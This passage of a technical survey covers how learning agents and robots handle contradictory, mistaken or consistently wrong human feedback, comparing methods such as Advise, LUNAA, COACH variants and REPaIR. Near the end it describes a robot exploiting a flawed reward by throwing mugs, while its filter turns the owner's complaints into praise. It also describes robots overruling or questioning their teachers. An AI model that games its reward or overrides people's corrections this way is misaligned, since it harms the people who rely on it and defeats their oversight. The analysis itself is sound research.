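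They reported earlier that people became more frustrated when an agent followed advice only some of the time, because it seemed to be ignoring them. This finding applies more directly to LUNAA, which does the same when it treats a piece of advice as doubtful. Someone who has reorganised the kitchen and has to say "right box" six times before the robot starts to follow the advice would probably be annoyed, even if the robot's statistics are sound.

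Overwriting old feedback with new works very well when the teacher has changed their mind, but badly when the teacher has made a mistake. One mistaken "left" replaces ten correct "rights", and the robot goes left every time until someone notices. In one of Krening and Feigh's simulations, agents repeatedly walked into walls because an instruction had carried over to a square next to a wall and the simulated teacher gave advice only 20% of the time. Krening and Feigh point out that a human teacher would see this and quickly correct it. That is a reasonable assumption for a game on a screen, but less reasonable for a robot that works while its owner is out.

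### Corrections that change the size of the step

In many robot tasks the action is a quantity, such as how fast to move an arm, and a person can say "more" or "less" without knowing the right value. Corrective Advice Communicated by Humans, the other algorithm known as COACH, learns from this kind of feedback. *Reinforcement learning of motor skills using Policy Search and human corrective advice* (Celemin, Maeda and colleagues, 2019) explains how the algorithm uses the record of earlier corrections.

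The agent counts "more" as +1 and "less" as −1, and learns a function H(s) that predicts which of them the person will say in state s. If the person keeps saying "more", H(s) approaches 1. If they alternate, it stays near 0. The agent then changes its action in the direction the person asked for, by

$$\text{change} = h \cdot e \cdot (|H(s)| + 0.05)$$

where h is the new correction and e is a fixed size that the designer chooses. The 0.05 keeps the step from shrinking to nothing, which would leave the person unable to change the action at all.

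Suppose that H starts at 0 and moves 30% of the way towards each new correction before the agent acts on it. The steps, as multiples of e, are then:

| Corrections | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More, more, more, more | +0.35 | +0.56 | +0.71 | +0.81 |
| More, less, more, less | +0.35 | −0.14 | +0.29 | −0.18 |

Repeated corrections enlarge the step and alternating ones shrink it, but with this learning rate the alternating steps settle at about 0.23, above the minimum of 0.05. If H changed more slowly, they would settle closer to the minimum.

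The reason for this design is that someone who keeps saying "more" probably wants a large change, while someone who alternates between "more" and "less" is probably fine-tuning around the right value. On this reading, the two words don't contradict each other, because the arm's speed changed from too slow to too fast in between.

The rule also partly protects against slips. If the person accidentally says "less" after four "mores", the arm slows by only 0.28e, whereas another "more" would have sped it up by 0.88e. If they meant it and keep saying "less", the next three steps are 0.19e, 0.45e and 0.63e, so a real reversal starts with small steps that later get larger.

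Five people used this kind of correction to improve the letters that a simulated robot arm drew. Correcting the arm during five attempts reduced the error by about 80%, while giving it five more demonstrations reduced the error by about 40%. Celemin and colleagues didn't compare the changing step with a fixed one in this experiment, so the result supports teaching with "more" and "less" but provides little evidence about whether using the record this way helps.

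Stored corrections can give the agent conflicting targets when it learns from them again later. Li, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues (2025), in *From Action Labels to Sets*, note that this family of algorithms turns each correction into a target. Suppose the arm moves at speed 2, the person says "faster", and the agent stores 3 as its target speed. Later, in the same state, the arm moves at 6, the person says "slower", and the agent stores 5. Both corrections were right, but the agent now has two targets for that state. To avoid this, designers often have to discard all but recent feedback.

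They solve this by storing a range instead of a target. In the simplest form, "faster" at speed 2 means any speed closer to 3 than to 2, which is anything above 2.5. "Slower" at speed 6 means anything below 5.5. Both corrections remain useful because the ranges overlap between 2.5 and 5.5, and further corrections narrow the overlap.

This could in principle be an excellent test for real contradictions. If a person says "slower" at a speed of 3 and "faster" at 5, the ranges are below 2.5 and above 5.5, and no speed fits both. But exact states rarely recur, so Li and colleagues train a neural network to prefer actions within the ranges instead of keeping a list of ranges for each state. They also give the ranges soft edges to allow for mistakes. Two incompatible corrections would probably produce some compromise, with no warning that the person had contradicted themselves.

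### Predicting the verdict when no state repeats

If no state repeats, the agent has no earlier feedback on the current state. It can instead train a model on earlier feedback to predict how the person will judge the new action, based on their judgments of similar cases. If the actual feedback differs from the prediction, the agent can treat it as a possible error.

*CANDERE-COACH* is a clear example. It extends Deep COACH, a neural-network version of Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans, with a classifier that takes a state and an action and predicts the probability of "good" and "bad". The designers first train this classifier on a few dozen pieces of feedback that they know to be correct. After that, the agent repeats the following steps as it learns:

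1. It stores each new verdict with its state and action, and draws a random batch from everything stored so far.
2. For each verdict in the batch, it calculates a loss of −log p, where p is the probability the classifier gave to what the person actually said. If the classifier was 90% sure of "good", then "good" has a loss of about 0.1 and "bad" a loss of 2.3.
3. It keeps the verdicts with the lowest losses. If it expects 30% of feedback to be wrong, it keeps 70% of the batch.
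4. It takes some of the verdicts with the highest losses and flips them, turning "good" into "bad" and the reverse.
5. It trains both the policy and the classifier on the kept and flipped verdicts.

The tests used three simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, finding a key to open a door, and landing a spacecraft. A program acted as the teacher, labeling each of the agent's actions "good" if it matched an expert policy's choice and "bad" otherwise. A fixed share of the labels were then flipped at random. With 30% of labels wrong and a limited amount of feedback, the new algorithm beat ordinary Deep COACH on all three tasks. With 40% wrong, it still did best, but its performance was unstable on the pole task and it scored below the 200 points that count as a successful landing on the spacecraft task.

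A version that discarded suspicious verdicts instead of flipping them failed to learn the landing task at all. Retraining the classifier also mattered. In the pole task, with 30% errors and 25 correct verdicts to start from, retraining raised the share of correct verdicts after filtering to about 95%. Without retraining, the share stayed around 70%, the same as with no filter, because the agent kept reaching situations that the classifier had never seen.

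The starting set also needs to be fairly clean. When its error rate was the same as that of the rest of the feedback, the algorithm still did well with 10% or 20% of the feedback wrong but began to perform poorly at 30%.

These are good results under favourable assumptions. The errors were random, equally likely for every verdict and constant over time, and the designers told the agent how common they were. *CANOR COACH* (Li, 2024), the thesis behind the method, adds a way to estimate the error rate from the data, so the designers no longer have to supply it. Neither work tested the method with human teachers.

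The fixed error rate also acts as a quota, so with a 30% error rate the agent sets aside three verdicts from a batch of ten. But a random batch contains fewer than three errors about 38% of the time, and the agent then discards or flips correct feedback. This happens even when no verdict is very surprising given the classifier's predictions, because step 3 only ranks the verdicts against each other.

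*CANDERE-COACH* assumes that each action in each state has one correct verdict that never changes, but teachers may change their standards as the learner's behavior changes. If a teacher praised leaving the mug on the table ten times and now says "bad", the classifier would probably label this an error, and the agent might change it to "good". The filter could then remove the feedback that the underlying algorithm, Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans, was designed to use.

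*Reinforced Interactive Continual Learning via Real-time Noisy Human Feedback* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks each label twice. The system learns to classify the relation between two things mentioned in a sentence, and a person corrects its answers. When a label arrives, the system tests whether its model rates that label at least as highly as every alternative. It repeats the test after it has collected a full set of examples and updated the model. If the label passes both tests, the system learns from it. If the label fails both, the system uses the sentence but ignores the label. If the results differ, it discards the example.

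The second test is a sensible precaution, since a mismatch may only mean that the model hadn't learned enough yet. It also needs no estimate of the error rate. But Yang and colleagues made the "human" labels by corrupting correct labels at random, so the experiment again provides little evidence about people who keep making the same mistake.

The assumption of a constant error rate looks especially doubtful for language models. *CleanRM* (2026) notes that annotators mostly agree when one response breaks an explicit instruction, but often differ when one response is more practical and the other more empathetic, since either choice can be reasonable. A filter that discards a fixed quota of comparisons would tend to remove the second kind, where annotators may really disagree, and keep too many mistakes in the easy ones. *CleanRM* therefore lets the error rate vary between comparisons and uses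 a small set of reliable comparisons as a guide.

A learner can also use noisy verdicts without deciding which ones are wrong. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) trains agents with an automatic judge that determines from the screen whether a task is complete. It treats the verdicts as yes-or-no rewards with some rate of false positives and false negatives. If those rates are known, the learner can correct for them on average. This avoids reversing a correct verdict, but it gives the agent no reason to ask about a particular contradiction.

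### How the rules handle the same reversal

The table compares the five main rules for a person who has given ten pieces of feedback, all favouring A. In the last column, the person wants A for blue mugs and B for orange ones, but the robot can't see colour.

| Rule | One slip in favour of B | A lasting switch to B | A difference the robot can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count all verdicts (Advise) | Almost no effect | Ten "bads" for A to return to 50% | Verdicts cancel if both colours are equally common |
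| Last ten pieces of advice (LUNAA) | Rejects it; A's factor falls to 0.8 | B gains trust on the sixth piece | Trusts neither if both are equally common |
| Newest advice overwrites | Does B until corrected | Does B immediately | Does whatever was right for the last mug |
| Step size from past corrections | Small step the wrong way | Small steps, then larger ones | Hovers between the two values |
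| Predict the verdict | Probably discards or flips it | May discard or flip B at first | Treats the rarer colour as noise |

The first two columns trade off against each other. On the first B, a slip and a change of mind produce exactly the same record, so any rule that ignores slips has to be slow to accept a change of mind. Designers can choose how quickly a rule accepts new feedback, and the right choice depends on whether slips or changes of mind are more common, and whether it is worse to follow a slip or to miss a change of mind. Overwriting makes sense when a person is watching and can correct the robot at once. A long memory makes more sense when a wrong action is dangerous or nobody will notice it soon.

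None of the rules solves the problem in the last column. Advise and LUNAA fall back on what the agent has learned from environmental reward, but that reward doesn't help either if it also depends on colour. Predicting the verdict may be the worst option. If 80% of mugs are blue, the classifier will learn to predict "left is good", and the agent may then flip the owner's correct complaints about orange mugs.

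### Recording why the verdict changed

Agents built on language models can store feedback as written notes, which can hold more information than a count. Many of them still overwrite old feedback with new. In *Distilling Feedback into Memory-as-a-Tool* (2026), a writing agent keeps files on its user's preferences and updates them when newer feedback contradicts them. In one example, it replaces "avoid experimental language" with "embrace lexical anarchy". If the user wanted lexical anarchy for only one poem, the agent has lost the original preference.

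Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *HabitusMem*, argue that if an agent overwrites or deletes old notes, it becomes impossible to tell whether a preference has changed or the user only asked the agent to stop using it. Keeping every note is no better, because nothing shows which of two contradictory notes is current. Their system stores each note with its evidence, the situations it applies to, and a status: active, superseded by a later preference, or retracted. An instruction for one delivery can then stay on file without affecting the next order.

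On 5,000 questions about users with long and changing histories, agents using these notes answered 54% and 48% correctly, depending on the underlying language model. With each model, that was almost five points better than the best competing memory system. The labels contributed fairly little to this. When Lu and colleagues trained a version without the evidence, scope and status labels, accuracy fell by 1.3 and 1.9 points. In a separate test of carrying out tasks such as ordering food, where each task was attempted four times, the version without labels completed more tasks on every attempt. Most of the gain in answering questions seems to come from learning to write notes that suit the current request.

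Other systems try to identify the cause of a contradiction when it happens. *PreCoMem* (2026) asks a language model whether the old note was always wrong or was true until something changed. It lowers the weight of a wrong note, and archives an outdated one before writing a new one. *MindMemOS* (2026) also checks whether a correction applies only to the current task and, if so, doesn't store it as a lasting preference. Δ and the consistency factor can't make these distinctions, but a written remark such as "I've moved the mugs to the right" often contains enough information to make them.

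A bare complaint usually doesn't show what went wrong. *RegimeCouncil* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that relies on a stored note about the user's city and later receives a complaint. The complaint shows that using the note did harm, but it fits three different explanations, and the assistant has little evidence for choosing between them. A robot faces much the same problem when a person presses "bad" after ten "goods".

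An agent can also miss the conflict. Suppose an owner who has always wanted mugs put in the dishwasher mentions that it has broken down. This doesn't contradict any earlier instruction, but the robot should stop loading the dishwasher. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested language models and memory systems on cases like this, in which a new fact makes an old note invalid without denying it. The best model got 55.2% right. Models often retrieved the new fact but still acted on the old one, so in those cases a better search of the record would not have helped.

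## Why consistent feedback can still be wrong

A person who makes the same mistake every time gives feedback that never contradicts itself. After ten mistaken "goods" for the left box, Advise will assign a probability close to 1 that the left box is correct, and after ten mistaken pieces of advice, LUNAA's consistency factor will be at its maximum. To detect the mistake, the robot needs information from a source other than the person's earlier feedback.

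### What agreement reveals about accuracy

Agreement does carry some information about accuracy. Solving the earlier formula for the agreement rate, A = C² + (1 − C)², for C gives

$$C = \frac{1 \pm \sqrt{2A - 1}}{2}$$

The two solutions always add up to 1, as with the 0.8 and 0.2 that both produce a rate of 0.68.

A longer record doesn't settle which one is correct. If the action is equally likely to be right or wrong to begin with, the probability of receiving g "goods" and b "bads" in a given order is

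$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[C^g(1-C)^b + (1-C)^g C^b\right]$$

Replacing C with 1 − C only swaps the two terms. "Good, good, bad" has a probability of 0.08 from either teacher, and any other sequence, whatever its length, is also equally likely from both.

An agent can break the tie if it knows something about the task. Suppose exactly one of six actions is right and the agent tries them all equally often. A teacher with C = 0.8 will then say "good" about 30% of the time, and one with C = 0.2 about 70% of the time. But real teachers also say "good" for other reasons, such as to encourage the learner, as Thomaz and colleagues suspected in their cake-baking study. An agent that relied on how often it heard "good" could mistake an encouraging teacher for one who is usually wrong. Designers can instead assume that the teacher is right more often than not, which is usually reasonable for a person's feedback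 as a whole but not for every state.

The formula also assumes that every verdict has the same chance of being wrong, whereas people's errors tend to cluster. Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz (2020), in *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback*, give the example of a teacher who doesn't know how far the joints of a robot arm can turn. This person's feedback will be wrong near the limits and fine elsewhere. If C varies between states, with an average of C̄, the agreement rate becomes

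$$A = \bar{C}^2 + (1-\bar{C})^2 + 2\,\mathrm{Var}(C)$$

The last term is the variance of C across states, and it makes a teacher whose errors cluster look more consistent than one who slips at random:

| Teacher | Accuracy | Two verdicts agree |
|---|---|---|
| Slips 20% of the time in every state | 80% | 68% |
| Guesses in 4 states out of 10, always right in the rest | 80% | 80% |
| Always wrong in 2 states out of 10, always right in the rest | 80% | 100% |
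| Always wrong in 8 states out of 10, always right in the rest | 20% | 100% |

The first three teachers are equally accurate, but the third, whose errors no amount of averaging will remove, has a perfect record.

Since a variance can't be negative, the simple formula still gives an upper limit on how often someone is right. Someone who agrees with themselves 68% of the time can be right at most 80% of the time, provided the right answers haven't changed in between. Low agreement is therefore real evidence that a teacher is unreliable, even though high agreement is only weak evidence of accuracy.

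A person can also give feedback by a clear rule that differs from the one the algorithm assumes. In *Multi-Channel Interactive Reinforcement Learning for Sequential Tasks* (Koert, Kircher and colleagues, 2020), people taught a robot to mix a cocktail by blocking its planned actions and rating the ones it carried out. When the robot's first suggestion was wrong, one participant gave a thumbs-down even after the robot had switched to the right action. The algorithm counted each thumbs-down against the right action, and the robot learned poorly.

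### Asking other people

A second teacher is one source of outside evidence. In *Should I Trust You?*, Love, Ajoodha and Rosman present a method for learning from several experts who may be unreliable. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends the framework behind Advise to several trainers and has the agent request their input where it is expected to be most useful.

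Adding teachers doesn't entirely remove the ambiguity. Suppose two teachers have C = 0.8 and a third has C = 0.2. The first two agree with each other 68% of the time, and each agrees with the third 32% of the time. If two teachers had C = 0.2 and one had C = 0.8, the figures would be the same. The agent can identify which teacher differs from the other two, but it has to assume the majority is right.

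That assumption fails when everyone makes the same mistake for the same reason. In the sorting experiment by Scherf and colleagues, the boxes had coloured labels that matched the colours of the objects, although the correct box depended on weight. People who had all seen these labels would probably have confirmed each other's errors. Annotators who all misread a criterion in the same way would cause the same problem for a language model.

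### Checking feedback against the task's score

In many tasks the agent already has evidence that doesn't come from any person, namely the environmental reward. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues use it in REPaIR (Revision Estimation from Partially Incorrect Resources), a filter that processes feedback before the learning algorithm uses it. After each episode, meaning one attempt at the task, the agent adds up all the reward it received. For each action in each state, it stores the highest total of any episode that included that action, written R_max. It then rescales these totals to lie between 0 and 1:

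$$\text{score}(s,a) = \frac{R_{max}(s,a) - \min R_{max}}{\max R_{max} - \min R_{max}}$$

The agent's trust in a "good" is this score, and its trust in a "bad" is 1 minus the score. The agent keeps the feedback if trust is at or above an upper threshold, inverts it if trust is at or below a lower threshold, and discards it otherwise.

Suppose the robot has never scored more than −10 in an episode where it put a heavy mug in the left box, but has scored 10 with the right box. If these are the lowest and highest totals on record, a "good" for the left box has a trust of 0, and the agent turns it into a "bad". The agent does this whether the person has said "good" once or fifty times, so the method is suitable for consistent mistakes.

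The researchers tested REPaIR on a simulated task in which the agent had to put four objects in one bin and two in another, then declare the task finished. The agent earned 100 points for finishing correctly, lost 10 for finishing with the wrong number of objects, and lost 1 for every other action. A program acted as the teacher, giving correct feedback in a randomly chosen share of states and incorrect feedback in the rest.

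They added REPaIR to existing algorithms that each have a setting for how far to trust the teacher. Two of these were Policy Shaping, with the setting C from Advise, and TAMER-P, in which the agent follows its prediction of the teacher's feedback with a probability that starts at p and shrinks over time. With REPaIR, they fixed the setting at 0.8. Without it, they tried ten settings, because a designer usually doesn't know in advance how good a teacher will be. The table shows how many of those ten the REPaIR version significantly beat, and how many significantly beat it:

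| States with correct feedback | Policy Shaping: beat / lost to | TAMER-P: beat / lost to |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 / 4 | 7 / 2 |
| 20% | 6 / 0 | 7 / 2 |
| 40% | 10 / 0 | 8 / 0 |
| 60% | 5 / 3 | 0 / 4 |
| 80% | 5 / 2 | 0 / 4 |
| 100% | 6 / 3 | 3 / 5 |

REPaIR was most useful when feedback was correct in 40% of states. This makes sense because no single trust setting suits a teacher who is right in some states and wrong in a slightly larger number.

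The paper's main result is weaker than it sounds. The paper reports that REPaIR matched or improved performance at all six levels of feedback quality with Policy Shaping and at five of the six with TAMER-P. "Matched or improved" means that REPaIR did at least as well as most of the ten settings. With TAMER-P at 60% and 80% correct feedback, REPaIR beat none of the settings and lost to four. With Policy Shaping, five of the ten settings had C below 0.5, so the agent treated praise as evidence against an action. Beating those five is not very impressive when 80% of states have correct feedback.

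With Policy Shaping, REPaIR only outperformed an agent that received no feedback when at least 60% of states had correct feedback. With TAMER-P, the threshold was 80%. In principle, an agent could learn as much from a teacher who is always wrong as from one who is always right by inverting all the feedback, but it needs to collect a good deal of reward before it knows what to invert. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues acknowledge that once the agent has fully learned which actions are best, correcting the feedback no longer serves any purpose.

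Another weakness of the scoring rule is that it keeps only the best total. Suppose the agent removes a correctly placed object, puts it back and finishes the task. The two wasted actions reduce its total from 94 to 92. If the lowest total on record is about −15, removing the object gets a score of 0.98. A teacher who rightly calls that action "bad" gets a trust of only 0.02. This is below the lower threshold of 0.05 that the researchers used for both algorithms in the table, so the agent turns the criticism into praise. REPaIR is good at identifying actions that ruin an episode but can't reliably identify those that only waste time. This may be one reason it often did worse than TAMER-P alone when feedback was perfect, although the researchers attribute the loss to REPaIR assigning good feedback less trust than it could.

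A second experiment tested REPaIR on a real robot arm that had to find and grasp a cup. The feedback came from a camera system that tracked whether the gripper was getting closer to the cup, but the arm blocked the camera's view in a quarter of the states. Over 40 episodes, Policy Shaping earned a total reward of 1,788 with REPaIR. Without REPaIR, it earned 1,680 at C = 0.8 and 1,027 at C = 0.2. Each version was run only five times and the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.44), so the experiment shows that REPaIR can run on a robot but not that it helps. No human teacher took part in either experiment.

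### A robot that questions its teacher

Koert and colleagues let the robot object to advice but left the decision to the person. When the person recommends an action that the robot's Q-values don't support, the robot questions the advice with a probability called self-confidence. This probability starts at 0, so the robot accepts all advice at first. After an initial phase of seven episodes, it rises by 0.2 per episode until it reaches 1. When the robot questions advice, it uses a message on the tablet to name the action it rates higher and ask whether that is okay, and the person can agree or insist on the original action.

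They tested this with 20 people on an earlier version of the weight-sorting task, with blue and orange objects and two boxes. Participants didn't know that weight mattered and couldn't have judged it by eye, but after each object they saw whether the robot had put it in the correct box. Each person taught the robot twice for 20 episodes, once mainly by recommending actions and once by rating actions afterwards. Both times, they could also block an action before the robot carried it out.

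All the robots learned to sort perfectly within 20 episodes. They took a median of 12 episodes with action advice and 11 with ratings, compared with 16.5 for simulated robots that learned alone, and both differences were statistically significant. So people sped up learning even though they didn't know the sorting rule.

It is less clear how much the questioning contributed. People knew that the robot had to go to the object, pick it up and carry it to a box, and this part of their advice was correct. The study had no group of people teaching a robot that never questioned them. The simulation did include this comparison. Random advice about the boxes slowed learning, and adding self-confidence made the robot slightly faster than one learning alone. But the simulated teacher accepted every objection. The researchers also tuned the self-confidence schedule by hand to match the time the robot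 needed to learn this task, and they say that it isn't a true measure of whether the robot's policy is correct.

Real people were less willing to accept the robot's suggestions, and only 8 of the 20 accepted all of them. Six refused more than 60%, including one who refused them all. Some people refused once or twice to see what would happen, then began to accept. One participant felt that they and the robot had become a real team, while another complained that it wanted "to force your opinion on me". Participants asked for reasons, and wanted to know whether the robot could see colours or measure weight. Knowing this would have helped, because a robot that measures weight has a good reason to disagree with someone who is sorting by colour.

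People may also have adjusted their own teaching. Between the first and second rounds, the median number of inputs about which box to use fell from 29 to 21, and the median number of "I don't know" answers rose from 5 to 11.5. Neither change was statistically significant, though the drop in inputs came close (p = 0.052). If the effect is real, letting teachers see the results of their advice may remove some consistent mistakes before the robot has to detect them.

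### Trust that varies between states

This kind of self-confidence grows at the same rate everywhere, so the robot starts to doubt good advice about grasping at the same time as bad advice about boxes. LUNAA avoids this by keeping separate estimates for each state, based on two kinds of outside evidence as well as the consistency factor.

The first is *retrospective optimality*, which Scherf and colleagues adapted from REPaIR. It uses the same score as above, but applies it to actions that the person advised. The second is signs of hesitation. The simplest of these is response time, which the agent converts into a certainty between 0 and 1:

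$$\text{certainty} = 1 - \frac{RT - RT_{min}}{RT_{max} - RT_{min}}$$

Responses faster than RT_min count as fully certain and those slower than RT_max as fully uncertain. The agent can calculate a similar measure of certainty from how much the person's face moves.

Using the lowest of the three indicators as trust is cautious, since one poor indicator is enough to make the agent reject even good advice. An average would let perfect consistency make up for very poor results, which would defeat the purpose of adding outside evidence.

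The first test used a simulated grid of 20 squares. The agent earned 100 points for reaching the goal, and lost 100 for walking into a fire and 1 for each ordinary step. For the first 20 episodes, a simulated teacher gave correct advice everywhere except on one square, where the correct move was "right". On that square, the teacher picked one of the three wrong directions at random in one version of the test and always advised "up" in the other.

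Random wrong advice was easy to detect because none of the three directions makes up much more than a third of the advice for long, so the consistency factor soon falls to 0 for all of them. Using only consistency and retrospective optimality, LUNAA learned significantly faster than both an agent with steadily rising self-confidence and an agent without advice.

In another test, the teacher always advised "up", which was right on every square but one. The same version of LUNAA then did no better than the agent with rising self-confidence (p = 0.605), and both were significantly slower than the agent that learned alone.

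The consistency factor stays at 1, so it doesn't detect the error. Retrospective optimality could have detected it, but it has the weakness described above. If the agent takes one wrong step, recovers and reaches the goal, "up" gets nearly the maximum score. As printed, the algorithm also credits advice with the episode's total even if the agent rejected that advice. An agent that ignores "up" and reaches the goal by another route can therefore increase its trust in "up".

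Adding hesitation cues solved the problem in simulation. The simulated teacher had a certainty between 0.8 and 1 when giving correct advice and between 0 and 0.2 when giving wrong advice, with a 5% chance of the reverse. With all three indicators, LUNAA learned significantly faster than all the alternatives, including learning alone. It still beat learning alone when half of the correct advice looked uncertain, but it was slower than learning alone when half of the wrong advice looked certain. Trusting wrong advice therefore harms learning more than doubting correct advice, at least in this grid.

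### Wrong advice without hesitation

Whether this works in practice depends on whether people hesitate when they are wrong. The sorting tasks with 28 people tested this in three conditions:

- Participants sorted blue and orange objects into two boxes and never learned whether the robot had chosen the correct box.
- They did the same, but saw the result after each episode.
- They sorted objects into boxes labelled "light", "medium" and "heavy". They had practised with containers full of feathers or stones, and then also had to judge unfamiliar ones, such as a mixture of the two or a container of screws.

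As intended, people gave good advice about the general steps and much worse advice about the boxes. Scherf and colleagues recorded the advice from the first two conditions and used it to train simulated learners. LUNAA, again without hesitation cues, learned significantly faster than the agent with rising self-confidence, but the difference was small, with medians of 4.6 and 5.3 (presumably episodes, though the paper doesn't give a unit).

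Response times depended on whether people had a reason to doubt themselves:

| Condition | Advice about boxes | Other advice |
|---|---|---|
| Colours, no results shown | 1.60 s (faster) | 1.81 s |
| Colours, results shown | Significantly slower than other advice | – |
| Weights, familiar objects | 1.17 s (faster) | 1.27 s |
| Weights, unfamiliar objects | 2.56 s (slower) | 1.27 s |

The figures are medians. In the first condition, people gave their least accurate advice faster than their other advice, because they thought they knew the rule and had seen no evidence against it. A robot that relied on response time would have trusted their advice about boxes slightly more than their advice about picking up the object. People slowed down once they saw that some of their choices were wrong. Hesitation can therefore show that a person suspects a mistake, but it can't reveal mistakes they are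 unaware of. The times are also grouped by type of advice rather than by whether the answer was right, so they don't directly measure how well hesitation predicts errors.

Even for unfamiliar objects, the signal was much weaker than in the simulation. Scherf and colleagues set RT_min to the average response time, so faster responses counted as fully certain. The median certainty for unfamiliar objects was 0.83, or 0.90 after averaging with the measure from facial movement. If the other indicators are at their maximum, a certainty of 0.90 gives the agent only a 10% chance of rejecting the advice, compared with 80% or more for most wrong advice in the grid. Different limits on response time would help, but the agent would then also reject more good advice.

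Facial movement added little because it didn't clearly separate certain from uncertain advice. The researchers also had to exclude seven participants with beards because the software couldn't track their faces well.

### How well a machine can read hesitation

A later study, *Are You Sure?* (Scherf, Gasche and colleagues, 2024), looked at more signals. The researchers asked 27 people to decide which of two fruits was heavier, or which of two briefly shown images contained more dots, and to rate how certain they were of each answer. Uncertain answers took 2.98 seconds on average, compared with 1.69 for certain ones. A classifier that combined response time with facial expression, gaze, head movement and voice identified uncertain answers with 72.5% accuracy. Ten people who watched the recordings reached 69.6%, a small but significant difference.

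Response time alone reached 71.3% accuracy, which was not significantly worse than all the signals together, so a robot may get most of the benefit by measuring only response time. But the accuracy of each signal varied a lot between people. For one participant, response time was 89% accurate and facial expression only 47%, while for another, facial expression was 82% accurate and response time 63%. A robot that works with the same person for months could learn which signals to use for that person, which seems more promising than using one classifier for everybody.

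The classifier predicts how certain people say they are, not whether they are right. The researchers warn that stated certainty is not the same as correctness and that people sometimes misjudge their own certainty. One participant said she tended to show her uncertainty to avoid embarrassment, so these signals are partly meant for whoever is watching.

### How far the robot can trust itself

LUNAA's trust in the person varied by state, but its trust in its own policy rose on the same fixed schedule in every state. A robot that has grasped objects hundreds of times but only once carried a heavy one to the right-hand box has good reason to rely on its own policy for grasping, but not for placing heavy objects.

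*Sachbericht zum Verwendungsnachweis des vom BMFTR geförderten Vorhabens* (Koert, Kempf and colleagues, 2025), the final report of a German research project, describes a follow-up to LUNAA that addresses this problem. Lisa Kempf, who published the original LUNAA paper under the name Scherf, and her colleagues compared five ways to estimate how uncertain the robot's policy is in each state. They combined these estimates with trust in the person's advice and added a classifier that uses several signals to detect human uncertainty.

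In a simulated grid with partly wrong advice, the new version learned faster than LUNAA. The team then tested it on a robot with 26 participants, who gave real advice about things that were hard to perceive. According to the report, these experiments confirmed that human uncertainty is a useful sign of unreliable advice, and the new method was more robust to wrong advice than one that used the same trust in the robot's policy for all states. The report gives no figures for these comparisons, so the size of the improvements is unclear.

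Estimating the robot's own uncertainty should help especially with consistent mistakes. Once the robot has tried both boxes often enough to know which one earns more, it can overrule a confident person without waiting for a contradiction or a pause, but before then it has no good basis for overruling anyone.

### When the score itself is wrong

REPaIR, Koert's self-confidence and retrospective optimality all use the environmental reward to judge the person. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues say their method needs a correct reward function, because an agent with an imperfect teacher and no other information can't tell what behaviour people want. But designers often bring in a person because the reward is missing or wrong. *CANDERE-COACH* points out that even carefully designed reward functions contain errors that agents can exploit. TAMER has no environmental reward, so these checks can't be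 used with it.

A wrong reward can make the agent reverse good advice, which is worse than ignoring it. Suppose the robot earns 10 points for every mug in the correct box and loses none for damage. It learns to throw the mugs in, which is quick and earns full points. The owner says "bad" every time. Since throwing is part of the highest-scoring episodes on record, REPaIR gives the owner's feedback a trust of 0 and turns it into praise.

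The objection is much weaker when the person's feedback only speeds up learning than when it defines the task. In the cup experiment, the robot could detect success because its gripper didn't close completely. This signal is hard to get wrong, and feedback about each movement only helped the robot succeed sooner. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues also argue that simple rewards, which give points for reaching the goal and subtract some for clear failures, are easier for people to write than detailed ones. This is a fair defence for the tasks they tested. But the simpler the reward, the less it specifies about *how* the robot should do the task, which was the mug owner's complaint.

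A sensible rule would let the reward overrule the person only on questions that the reward measures. If the owner says that a mug belongs on the left but the reward is higher for putting it on the right, the robot has grounds to doubt the owner. It has no such grounds when the owner objects to the throwing, because the reward doesn't measure that. But the robot can apply this rule only if it knows what the feedback refers to, and "bad" on its own could refer to either the mug's position or the throwing.

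Designers can also limit the damage by setting REPaIR's lower threshold below 0. The agent then never inverts feedback, so a wrong reward can only make it discard correct complaints. This would lose part of the benefit when the teacher is wrong. Asking the person, as Koert and colleagues did, is safer still, because the person can insist. But the robot's Q-values come only from rewards, including those for any subgoals that the person defined before training. Insisting changes the robot's next action but not its Q-values, so it will raise the same objection again. One of Koert's participants wanted a way to tell the robot "don't do what you think but what I want".

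## How inconsistent feedback slows learning

Suppose a teacher is right more often than not, and the robot has a sensible rule for handling contradictions. It will still learn more slowly than it would from a teacher who never errs. The argument for this has four premises:

1. Each verdict is evidence about which action is right.
2. The more errors a teacher makes, the weaker the evidence each verdict provides.
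3. An agent needs more weak verdicts than strong ones to reach the same confidence.
4. In a task with many steps, the agent has to act before it has collected them all, and it pays for the mistakes it makes in the meantime.

Elementary statistics turns the first three premises into numbers, as long as errors are independent. How much the fourth adds depends on the task.

### How many verdicts a teacher has to give

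Take one yes-or-no question, such as whether heavy mugs belong in the left box. The person answers it n times, each answer is correct with probability C, which is above one half, and the robot goes with the majority. On average a share C of the answers will be correct, so the majority can only be wrong if the actual share falls short of C by at least C − ½. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits the chance of such a shortfall:

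$$P(\text{majority wrong}) \le e^{-2n(C-1/2)^2}$$

For a 5% chance of error, this gives n = ln 20 / 2(C − ½)². Because the gap between C and one half is squared, halving it (from C = 0.9 to C = 0.7, for example) quadruples the number of verdicts. The formula is cautious, and smaller majorities are enough in practice:

| Accuracy C | Information per verdict | Verdicts according to the formula | Smallest sufficient majority vote | Average if the robot can stop early |
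|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 bit | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 bits | 10 | 3 | 2.4 |
| 0.75 | 0.19 bits | 24 | 9 | 5.6 |
| 0.6 | 0.03 bits | 150 | 67 | 37 |

In the last column, the robot stops asking once one answer is far enough ahead for Advise to give it a probability of at least 95%.

The second column measures the loss in another way. One bit is what the robot learns when someone who is always right answers a question with two equally likely answers. A teacher with accuracy C provides 1 − H(C) bits per verdict, where

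$$H(C) = -C\log_2 C - (1-C)\log_2(1-C)$$

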